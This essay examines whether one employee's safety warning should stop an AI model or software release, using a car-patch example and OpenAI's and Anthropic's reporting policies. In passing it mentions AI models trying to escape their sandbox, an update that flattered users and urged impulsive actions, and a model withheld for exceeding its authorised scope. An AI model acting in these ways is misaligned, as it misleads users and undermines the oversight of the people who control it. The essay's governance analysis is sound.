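# Whether an employee's safety warning should stop a software or AI model release

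## What is being decided when an employee objects to a release

A release means making a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, a model update or a software patch available to users. Each release depends on someone's judgement that the new version is safe enough, and employees who worked on it sometimes disagree. A warning is an employee's statement, made inside the company, that a planned release is unsafe. The company then has to decide how to respond, often shortly before the launch date.

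Suppose a carmaker has found that its software sometimes switches the headlights off for a second or two at night. A patch that fixes this is due out tomorrow. This afternoon an engineer tells her manager that the patch can delay the brakes. She saw it happen once on a test bench and has not been able to reproduce it.

Her warning raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the company may withhold the patch. It usually may, subject to any legal duty to repair known faults quickly. Companies do hold back finished work on their own judgement. In September 2026, the AI developer OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what it was authorised to do.

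The other, much harder question is whether one employee's word should be enough to make the company wait. The engineer may have seen a real defect that every test missed, or just a loose cable. If her word is enough, a mistaken warning leaves drivers with failing headlights for longer than necessary. Otherwise, the people responsible for meeting tomorrow's release date also decide whether to believe her.

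### Delaying a product and delaying a fix

When a company delays a new product, users go without any benefits it would have brought, and the company loses revenue and perhaps ground to competitors. But the delay doesn't expose anyone outside the company to a new danger.

A patch is different because users already have the fault. Safety engineers would call the engineer's patch safety-relevant because it changes software already in use in a way that removes, adds or alters a risk of harm to people. If the company holds the patch back, drivers will be exposed to the headlight fault every night until there is another fix. The company therefore has to compare the patch with the software drivers have now, and even a patch with a serious flaw could be safer.

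Splitting the patch, so that the headlight repair goes out tomorrow and whatever touches the brakes is held back, can be difficult. John Vangelov of Ford explained why at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Software Updates in Automotive Electronic Control Units* (2017). A modern car contains many small computers, each running functions such as the engine or the anti-lock brakes, and together they can hold more than 10 million lines of code, against about 50,000 in the 1980s. Manufacturers often built the software so that it could only go out as a whole package. "If I have to deliver an update to a module, I'm updating everything," Vangelov said. Some faults also lie in the communication between two computers, so engineers have to repair both together, and Vangelov could imagine things going wrong if only one received new software. An interrupted update to the engine controller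 might also leave it unable to resume. Carmakers may have separated these systems better since 2017, but the difficulty remains wherever one package carries several changes.

The separation is harder still for AI models. A programmer can list the lines of code changed by a conventional patch. A developer updates a model by training it further, which adjusts the numerical weights that produce all of its behaviour, and no list of the resulting changes exists. An update might teach a chatbot to respond better to users in crisis and, through the same training, make it flatter everyone else. OpenAI has acknowledged that after one update, its GPT-4o model validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions in ways the company had not intended and did not catch before launch. Such updates are routine, and Willison (2025) noted that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had gone through five major ones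 since launch.

GPT-6.1 Astra was a mixed case of this kind. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and stopping it from giving up too easily when a task becomes difficult. The new model gave up less readily than its predecessors, so withholding it left users with a known shortcoming, though hardly a dangerous one. Unlike the engineer at the carmaker, who can point to the brakes, an employee who objects to a model update may have only a pattern of odd behaviour as evidence. But the people who want to launch the update are in a similar position, because they cannot list everything it will change.

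### Where a warning can enter a release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process of developing and releasing a model into research, internal deployment (wider use by the company's own staff) and external deployment (the release itself). A model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Other developers' processes will differ in the details.

**Training** comes first. Developers train a model on a vast body of text, then refine it with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on some measure. An ordinary update usually repeats only the refining. During training, a researcher might warn that the measure rewards the wrong thing, or that the model is trying to escape its sandbox, the sealed environment it runs in. No user has the model yet, so stopping does not directly harm users.

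Delay can be costly for a company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models that OpenAI meant to deploy, with its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI said that meeting the stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered that substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic used the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

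**Evaluation** overlaps with training and continues after it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes tests that estimate whether a model has reached a new tier of risk, supplemented by experts who deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of it. OpenAI treats a single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. An employee who says the tests missed something is therefore making a claim the company already accepts in principle. Acting on the warning means designing another test and waiting for the result.

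Two features of this framework mean that employees may notice problems the formal tests miss. It focuses on severe harm, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A model that gives bad advice to diabetics could hurt people without causing harm on that scale. The framework also allows lighter evaluations when the company releases an updated version of a model, so someone who has spent a week using the update may know something about it that hasn't been measured.

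**Safety review** turns the test results into a recommendation. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The group then estimates the remaining risk and, as OpenAI explained in April 2025, recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Raising a warning is probably least disruptive at this point, because the group has the evidence in front of it, the decision is still open, and one more experiment may be enough to address the concern.

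**Approval** follows. OpenAI writes down why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An objector can challenge the specific claims in these documents. An employee who can show that one of the listed conditions has already occurred has a much stronger warning than one who has a general sense of unease. But stopping the release now means reversing a decision that managers have signed, and customers may have made plans around the date.

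Staff may already be using the model by this time. Internal deployment gives many more people a chance to notice faults, but the company's own work also begins to depend on the model. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses newly trained models to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A delay like this gives employees time to object while stopping would not yet disrupt other projects.

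**Staged rollout** means releasing to a small share of users first and widening the release only if no fault appears. If a warning arrives at this stage, the company can stop before the release reaches most users. The method works well for common faults but poorly for rare ones. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing among the first 1,000. Staging a patch also leaves the old fault in place for everyone still waiting for the update.

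Monitoring continues after the model is released. OpenAI lists escalation by employees among the ways it detects safety incidents, along with automated systems, user complaints, and notices from regulators or the press. Escalation means passing a warning to someone with more authority or independence than the person who first received it. After launch, the employee can check her warning against what users are experiencing, but some users may already have been harmed.

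**Rollback** returns users to the previous version, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. It limits further damage but cannot undo what has happened, and rolling back the carmaker's patch would bring back the headlight fault. Rollback is impossible once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. A warning about an open model therefore has to succeed before the release. When OpenAI delayed an open model in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave as one reason that the company could not recall the weights once they were out, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, citing TechCrunch.

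### What kind of objection it is

The engineer's statement about the brakes is a warning in the strict sense because it is a testable claim about the world.

Suppose an engineer and her colleague agree that a patch to fix a car's headlights will delay the brakes on about one journey in ten million. He considers that tolerable in exchange for working headlights, and she does not. This is a disagreement of judgement, which more bench testing will not settle. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it was well-intentioned, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That seems fair up to a point, since a company would release very little if every disagreement stopped a launch. But a manager under pressure can easily mistake a warning for a disagreement and conclude that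 the engineer is just more cautious than her colleagues. One way to tell them apart is to ask her what result would change her mind and, if she can name one, to run the test.

A report of a broken rule is different because the company can confirm it without first settling how dangerous the patch is. If the team skipped a brake test that company procedure requires, the report is correct even if the patch turns out to be harmless, and the remedy is clearly to run the missing test. In practice the categories overlap. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it manages severe risks, as an example of a safety concern. A skipped test could therefore be either, depending on why the team skipped it. The choice matters because OpenAI investigates misconduct, but for a safety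 concern it mainly checks that the right people are deciding with enough information.

Whistleblowing means reporting danger or wrongdoing through a formal channel, inside or outside the organisation. The engineer is giving a warning if she speaks up in the launch meeting, and she is also blowing the whistle if she makes the same statement to a confidential reporting line or a regulator. OpenAI considers ordinary discussion, including during launches, often the best place to raise safety concerns, but it also tells staff that they may go to an outside authority at any time without notifying the company. An outside authority is unlikely to act by tomorrow morning, though, so people inside the company will almost certainly decide whether this patch goes out.

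### Advice, a hold and a veto

The claim that a warning should "stop" a release can mean several things. The weakest is that the warning is advice that the person in charge must hear but may reject. Much of the formal safety process at AI companies works this way. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, even the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees the result.

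A hold is a temporary stop that lasts until a named check or decision is complete. For example, OpenAI (2025) stated in an update on its voluntary commitments that its board committee may delay a release until the company has dealt with the safety concerns. For the carmaker, a hold might mean delaying the patch until two other engineers have repeated the bench test 500 times. Naming the check is essential because a hold that lasts "until we are comfortable" has no clear end, and a series of such holds can prevent a release permanently without anybody having decided to.

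Someone with a veto can refuse a release, and the people running the launch cannot override that refusal. The holder does not have to be right, or to finish a check by any particular date.

A mistaken hold delays the release for as long as the check takes, but losses from a mistaken veto accumulate until its holder relents. One can therefore consistently think that one engineer's word is enough to justify a day of testing and far from enough to block the patch indefinitely. Most of the difficulty in her case arises when the day of testing ends and nobody has reproduced or explained the fault.

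Some companies have decided in advance how to handle that kind of doubt. When OpenAI's automated monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary during training, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity, Help Net Security reported. The rule covers alarms about model behaviour, not warnings from employees. Ford applied a similar rule to software updates. According to Vangelov, its system checked a car's parts before delivering new software and sent nothing if it did not recognise the configuration, because Ford could not predict the result. Stopping is a reasonable default for a training run, which can safely wait. It is harder to justify for Ford's unrecognised car or the engineer's patch, because the driver keeps using the old software in the meantime.

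## How a warning reaches the people who decide

An employee's warning has to pass from person to person until it reaches someone who can delay the release, and anyone along the way may misunderstand it or be too busy to read it. It also has no deadline like the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for an automated alarm.

Many warnings are probably raised and settled in conversation. An engineer mentions a problem to the person running the launch, who fixes it or explains why it is harmless, and nobody writes anything down. Employees with larger worries sometimes go directly to top executives. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly over the dangers of AI. Afterwards some employees of the leading AI companies urged top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). A persuaded executive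 can act the same day. But this route favours people whom executives already listen to, and it may leave no record that anyone raised the problem.

A formal channel should give every employee someone to send a warning to, a record of it and some kind of answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for their channels, which work quite differently.

### OpenAI's two tracks

The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI adopted in January 2026 defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's products, models or services could harm customers, third parties or society. The concern doesn't have to involve a broken rule. The employee also doesn't have to be right, as long as she reasonably believes the matter needs more attention.

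OpenAI wants an employee with a safety concern to start with the people she works with, because judging the concern takes a lot of context. This is sensible, since a colleague who has read the training logs may understand in ten minutes what would take an outsider a day. But that colleague may also have spent three months trying to get the model out and be reluctant to delay it. OpenAI therefore expects managers to take concerns seriously and escalate them promptly, and it lets the employee bypass her team and go to the Compliance department at any time.

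An OpenAI employee can report a safety concern to Compliance under her own name or through the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that Compliance manages and that has run around the clock since April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance staff can send an anonymous reporter questions without learning who she is, and OpenAI states that it cannot see the metadata that would identify her. The details of her report may still identify her. If only three people ran the test she describes, for example, her manager can probably guess who reported it.

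Compliance records the concern and reviews it with experts in the subject. They ask whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. If so, they may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that belongs to those people. Otherwise they can escalate it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee of the board.

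Suppose a researcher warns that an updated chatbot flatters users who describe delusions. Compliance asks an expert, who finds that the Safety Advisory Group has already read a test report on flattery. The review could end there, even if the researcher thinks the group made a terrible decision. She has a much stronger case if she has 40 transcripts that the group never saw, because the group then decided on incomplete information. An employee using this channel should therefore say what information the decision-makers are missing, as well as why she thinks they are wrong.

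Reports of misconduct follow a stricter procedure:

- OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
- It checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns the case to a team.
- For a credible allegation, an investigator gathers documents, interviews those involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
- The employee receives an update within 30 days of her report, barring extenuating circumstances.

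OpenAI does not apply the time limits for misconduct investigations to safety concerns. Compliance is supposed to help ensure "timely consideration", and it tells anonymous reporters when the review has ended. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. There is a reasonable case for the difference, since investigators of misconduct have to establish what somebody did and be fair to the accused, whereas a safety concern may need only a technical answer, which an informal review could well provide in an afternoon. But the employee has no date after which she can say the company is late, and even the misconduct deadlines are too long for a release due tomorrow.

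The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, had criticised OpenAI's earlier three-page policy and discussed its findings with the company. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. It called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. It counted the new deadlines among the main improvements, though they appear only in the procedure for misconduct.

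AIWI still found gaps that are important for a disputed release. It could not tell how independent Compliance is of OpenAI's lawyers and executives, or whether the experts who review safety concerns come from inside or outside the company. The policy also provides no appeal, so if Compliance decides that the matter is in the right hands, the employee has no stated way to take it to the board committee herself.

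In October, Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026) still cited the January version. The next month, OpenAI announced that people from four outside organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". They would understand the technology without answering to the launch team, but employees' access to them is limited. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors from Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. For now, an employee cannot count on this route to keep her warning confidential from the company.

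### Anthropic's reports of broken rules

Anthropic's published reporting channel covers possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company first published the reporting rules in December 2025, revised them internally in February 2026, and posted the revision in March, according to its update log (Anthropic, 2026). The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation. The informal option helps an employee who is unsure whether any rule covers what she has seen. But an informal inquiry does not count as a report, so asking a question may not start an investigation.

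At Anthropic, an employee raises a safety warning by filing a report, either under her name or anonymously. Anonymous reports go through a tool from an outside company, NAVEX (AIWI, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025). By default, the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 2026, the officer who receives employees' reports also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, so an employee who reports that a release breaks the rules may be writing to the person who approved it. Employees can choose another recipient, and the options include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. At least one board member must receive any report about the officer's own conduct.

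A report that "this approved release breaks the policy" doesn't clearly count as a report about the officer's conduct, because the officer might have relied in good faith on a faulty test. An employee who wants a board member to see the report should probably say outright that the officer approved the release and explain why that approval is part of the problem.

Anthropic commits to investigating every report promptly, documenting the findings and correcting any breach it confirms. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, confirmed or not. If Anthropic confirms a breach and finds a material safety risk, it tells the board promptly and may also tell the public. Anthropic promises more here than OpenAI, which commits only to reviewing safety concerns. But the commitment is again weak on timing, because "promptly" could mean an hour or three weeks, and an unconfirmed report might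 not reach the board until the quarterly update, when users may have had the model for months.

The subject matter is also much narrower. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A model that gives diabetics the wrong insulin dose could kill people, yet an employee who discovers this may have found no breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI noted in December 2025 that Anthropic handled other kinds of misconduct under policies it had not published. Staff may therefore have a good way to report the insulin problem, but outsiders cannot examine it.

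A channel for reporting broken rules becomes less useful as the rules become more flexible, and even a catastrophic danger can fall outside it. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it separated its own plans from the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not commit to follow alone. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals that it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments. An employee who can prove that the company will miss one of those goals before a launch has found a reason for concern, but not necessarily a case of noncompliance.

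Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports, which explain why the company believes the risks of its models are justified, with at least 200 employees. All staff with regular clearance receive a version with few redactions. This helps employees raise warnings because they can compare what they have seen with management's reasoning. If a report describes a safeguard as reliable but an employee has seen it fail, she knows which claim to challenge.

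These details can change quickly, so anyone about to file a report should check the current policy first. Anthropic revised the Responsible Scaling Policy five times between February and July 2026, counting the rewrite, and ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) lists a text dated 14 August.

### The release does not wait

Neither company has a rule that suspends a release when someone reports a concern about it, so the launch goes ahead on schedule unless somebody decides otherwise. OpenAI's review is designed, at most, to bring the concern to someone with more authority. Anthropic's corrective action could presumably include a delay, but only after an investigation has confirmed the breach.

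The companies may have good reasons not to let a report stop a release automatically, since a single anonymous employee could then repeatedly hold up a product used by millions. But under the present arrangement, a correct warning can still reach the right department too late. An employee who wants a release delayed has to ask for that explicitly. She should ask someone running the launch on the same day she files the report, because the reporting channel alone may not get her a delay.

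### What other companies disclose

Tracing a warning in the same way is impossible at most other AI developers. In January 2026, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published their whistleblowing policies. A month earlier, it had said the same of the French developer Mistral and noted that some of these companies had published parts of their policies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had previously found in its AI Safety Index that several developers had not published their policies, and called on them to do so.

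AIWI's *AI Companies* records that all of these companies disclose that they have a policy. Its comparison leaves out Microsoft. An unpublished policy could be excellent. AIWI thinks the unpublished ones are unlikely to be stronger than OpenAI's, but that is a guess based on the companies' reluctance to show them. A little outside evidence comes from an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, which placed Google, DeepMind's owner, among the bottom three.

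A company's published policy shows how it intends to handle warnings, but to find out how it does handle them, outsiders would need to know how many reports it received, how many changed a decision, how long the answers took and how many of the reporters later left. AIWI found no major AI company that published such figures. Anthropic has come closest, by informally sharing some information about the use of its channel during a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and by committing to monitor compliance with its reporting rules. Such disclosure is fairly common elsewhere. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

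### Whether internal channels work

Figures from AI companies are lacking, so the best evidence comes from business in general. In 2020 Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch published an analysis of nearly two million internal whistleblowing reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

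The association between more employee reports and fewer lawsuits may seem backwards, since one would expect a company with more wrongdoing to receive more complaints. It may be because employees report more when they expect someone to listen, and managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before a regulator finds it. However, the association does not show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. A well-run company might receive many reports and avoid trouble for other reasons, such as better training or more careful accountants. Separating these explanations would require knowing what happened when otherwise similar companies gained or lost a working reporting channel.

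The result also applies only imperfectly to a model release. Fines and lawsuits measure the trouble a company gets into, but a model can harm people in ways that nobody sues over. And while a company still benefits from uncovering in June an accounting fraud that an employee reported in March, a warning about tomorrow's release loses much of its value by the next day. The study is therefore a reason to welcome reports in general, but only weak evidence that any particular channel can stop a launch.

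A survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells compliance software, supports the same conclusion. Of the companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third uncovered more than 80% of the loss through their whistleblowing channels. EQS has a commercial interest in that finding, and it too concerns money lost through misconduct, not unsafe products.

A channel also helps only if people use it. AIWI, a whistleblowing charity, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and found that a large share did not know of or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." People who answer the charity's questions may be more distrustful than their colleagues. Still, an employee who expects such consequences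 will probably not tell the company what she knows.

AIWI supports its caution by noting that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. But three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had also tried internal channels first, so one would expect most victims of retaliation to have done so as well. Neither percentage shows how likely an employee is to face retaliation for reporting internally. AIWI's advice to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern still seems sound, if there is time.

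### What a usable warning contains

A reviewer in Compliance may know nothing about brakes or reinforcement learning, and may have an hour to decide whom to call. A usable warning lets the reviewer act without first interviewing the employee who wrote it. It identifies the release, the expected failure, the evidence, the employee's confidence, the check that would settle the matter and the date by which the employee needs an answer. The invented examples below show how the carmaker's engineer and a researcher worried about a chatbot might provide this information.

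| | Headlight patch | Chatbot update |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | Build 212, due out at 9 a.m. tomorrow | Monday's version, due out on Friday at noon |
| **Failure expected** | Brakes respond late after the headlights restart | Model encourages users to stop taking prescribed medicine |
| **Evidence** | One delay in 40 bench runs, log attached; not reproduced | 6 failures in 200 test conversations, against 1 in 200 for the current version; transcripts attached |
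| **Confidence** | About 20% that the patch is the cause | About 80% that the update is worse |
| **Check** | 500 more runs with new cables | 2,000 more conversations with each version |
| **Answer needed by** | Midnight tonight | Wednesday at 5 p.m. |

The engineer's warning is more useful because she gives a 20% chance that the patch delays the brakes. That chance is serious, and the figure shows that she has considered the loose cable. If she claimed to be certain and the cable turned out to be at fault, her colleagues would have less reason to believe her next time.

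The comparison with the current version also strengthens the researcher's warning. Six failures in 200 conversations would mean little if the model already in use failed just as often. Her evidence is still not conclusive, because if the two versions were equally likely to fail, the new one would have at least six of the seven failures about 6% of the time by chance. That is suggestive enough to justify the larger test she asks for.

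If the patch really delays the brakes once in every 40 runs, 500 further runs are almost certain to reveal it. If it does so once in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that none of the 500 runs will show the fault. The engineer and the launch manager should therefore agree beforehand on how rare a fault the test has to detect. Otherwise they may still disagree about whether a clean result shows that the patch is safe, with less time left to decide.

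An employee who believes that someone has broken a rule should name the rule in her warning. OpenAI handles intentional breaches on its misconduct track, which has deadlines. Anthropic's published channel covers a report only if it concerns a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy. She should also take care in collecting and sharing her evidence. OpenAI treats mishandling restricted data as misconduct, and it cited the mishandling of sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Pointing Compliance to a log on the company's system is safer than sending a copy to a friend at another laboratory.

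The engineer can work out her deadline backwards from the release. The patch goes out at 9 a.m., and 500 bench runs at a minute each take eight hours and 20 minutes, so they have to begin by 12:40 a.m. She asks for an answer by midnight because somebody must first find a free bench and two people willing to stay up. She should also write down what she wants to happen if nobody replies. The launch manager has to accept or refuse a request like "Please hold build 212 until the test is finished," but can easily leave "I have concerns about the brakes" until morning.

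## Who should have the power to stop a release

The engineer's request to hold build 212 is useful only if it reaches someone with the authority to grant it. That person is usually the launch manager or a more senior executive. A company could also let the engineer impose a short hold herself, give a veto to a safety officer outside the launch team, or leave the decision to someone outside the company.

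### Management hears the warning and decides

Ordinarily, anyone may object to a release, and the executives responsible for the product decide whether to go ahead. Supporters of this arrangement argue that the decision should belong to whoever is accountable for the whole outcome. The carmaker's executives will have to answer for a crash if the patch delays the brakes, but also for a crash if they hold the patch back and a driver's headlights fail. A reviewer whose only job is to prevent dangerous releases will probably escape blame for the headlight crash, and so has little reason to consider it. Executives may also know things that the engineer doesn't, such as how many drivers have reported failing headlights this week.

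Executives sometimes act on employees' warnings. OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns researchers raised during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

An executive who answers for everything still faces some consequences sooner than others. Everyone notices a missed launch date on the day, but a rare brake fault may take months to show up in accident reports, and by then nobody may connect it with the decision to release. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which relies on messages seen by The New York Times, describes two employees who told top executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on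 time. According to the employees, no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously.

One reply is that executives should keep the decision but face greater consequences for getting it wrong. OpenAI has suggested this for training runs. Its September 2026 guidelines would make the senior managers in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and would count both in their performance reviews, according to the Chinese-language report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from IT之家. That should help with failures that appear within a year or so, but it will help less with rare ones, because the manager may have received several good reviews before anything goes wrong.

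Management has its strongest claim to decide when people agree on the facts but disagree about the trade-off, as with the two colleagues who both expect the patch to delay the brakes on one journey in ten million. Its claim is weaker when the facts are in doubt, because somebody then has to investigate, and the launch manager has the least time to do it.

### Any employee can impose a short hold

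A hold rule would let any employee stop a release for a fixed period, such as a day, without asking permission. The hold would expire unless a reviewer outside the launch team extended it. Some hazardous industries have a similar rule, called stop-work authority, for physical work.

The argument for this rule is mainly about knowledge. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026, that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else." This is often true, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. The engineer, unlike the launch manager, was at the test bench when the brakes responded late. If she can only give advice, she has one afternoon to persuade someone who knows less about the brakes and has more reason to hope she is wrong. The power to impose a hold would give her a day to persuade a reviewer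 instead.

The rule also limits the delay a mistake can cause. If the fault turns out to be a loose cable, the carmaker loses at most a day.

OpenAI already accepts this reasoning for automated alarms. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that a highest-priority alert goes to the safety, security and research teams together. Under the 30-minute rule, nobody has to prove the danger is real first. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A company willing to use that much computing power on automated alarms could presumably accept an occasional day's delay when an employee raises one.

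Giving many employees the power to hold a release could lead to too many holds. Suppose 500 employees have this power, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistakenly holding any given release. If they act independently, about 39% of releases will be mistakenly held at least once. Restricting the power to the 30 people who worked most closely on the release would reduce this to about 3%. But it would also exclude someone in another department who had used the model for a week and noticed it giving dangerous advice.

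Employees could also use a hold rule to obstruct a release deliberately. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition for pacing AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed. Nothing suggests that the signatories would abuse a hold rule, but if each of them could impose a one-day hold, they could delay a single model for more than a year by taking turns. An employee with a grudge, or one secretly working for a competitor, could do serious damage with a much shorter delay.

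A company can prevent this by requiring new evidence for any hold after the first on a release, so 394 people with the same worry could delay it by only one day in total. Some holds would still be mistaken, but a reviewer could lift many of them within an hour or two. It therefore seems better to let many people call a hold and limit repeat holds than to restrict the power to a small team.

A harder objection to answer is that one day often isn't enough to settle the dispute. Even 500 clean bench runs could miss a rare fault, so opponents can fairly say that the company would lose a day and face the same argument the next morning. Supporters can reply that during the delay someone outside the launch team will read the evidence, which otherwise wouldn't happen. That review is worth delaying a new chatbot by a day. For a patch that repairs a dangerous fault, whether it is worth the delay depends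 on what could happen to users in the meantime.

### A safety officer or committee holds a veto

If a safety officer or committee outside the launch team has a veto, the release cannot go ahead until they agree. The team can ignore an adviser's memo, but it has to answer the objections of someone with a veto. A veto may improve releases even if its holder never uses it, because the team has a reason to bring its evidence early and to repeat doubtful tests before anyone asks.

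The accountability argument is stronger for a veto, because a mistaken one can last indefinitely. A safety officer who blocks the headlight patch for a month may never have to explain the accidents that happened in that month. Companies can reduce this problem by requiring the officer to compare the expected harm from the release with the expected harm from what users have now, and to record both.

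A veto is also only as independent as the person who holds it, and the company usually chooses that person. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* reports that under OpenAI's first framework for managing severe risks, the chief executive appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The company's Safety and Security Committee originally included chief executive Sam Altman and several senior staff, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

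*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under one vice-president. The vice-president, Mia Glaese, reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen (aidatumpoint, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*). Chen told staff that the company was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn." The merger may have advantages, since safety staff who work beside researchers can learn about a problem weeks before a formal review. But safety staff who want to block a model now have managers who are also responsible for producing it.

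Giving someone a veto can also change who gets the job. A chief executive might appoint a severe critic as an adviser, but prefer somebody more agreeable if the adviser could block a product worth billions of dollars. The company could end up with a reviewer who can stop dangerous releases but rarely notices them. A perceptive adviser who can only persuade might do more good.

Supporters of a veto would answer that the terms of the job can protect the person who holds it. The board could appoint the officer for a fixed term, set pay that doesn't depend on launch dates, and allow only itself to dismiss the officer. Governments can also add some protection. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed the company to restructure.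 Those agreements presumably make it harder for OpenAI to weaken his position quietly.

A company could also give several people a veto each. OpenAI's September guidelines propose this for training runs, according to IT之家. The reviewers would include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Suppose that three reviewers each refuse 5% of safe runs and approve 30% of dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they will block about 14% of safe runs and approve fewer than 3% of dangerous ones.

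In practice, the three reviewers' mistakes will not be independent. They all read the same safety case, which is the responsibility of the managers running the training, and if it omits a failed test, all three may miss the problem. Two of the three reviewers' posts are also research posts. Adding reviewers therefore helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent, and an employee who can tell them about the missing test may help more than a fourth reviewer would.

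### An outsider decides

A company could also need permission from an independent assessor or a regulator. An outsider does not lose a bonus or a career when a launch slips, and can apply the same standard to every developer, which removes one of the main reasons for hurrying. OpenAI has made a version of this argument. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose shared safety standards that would require a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. They argue that shared standards would stop careful companies from falling behind careless ones. They leave open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

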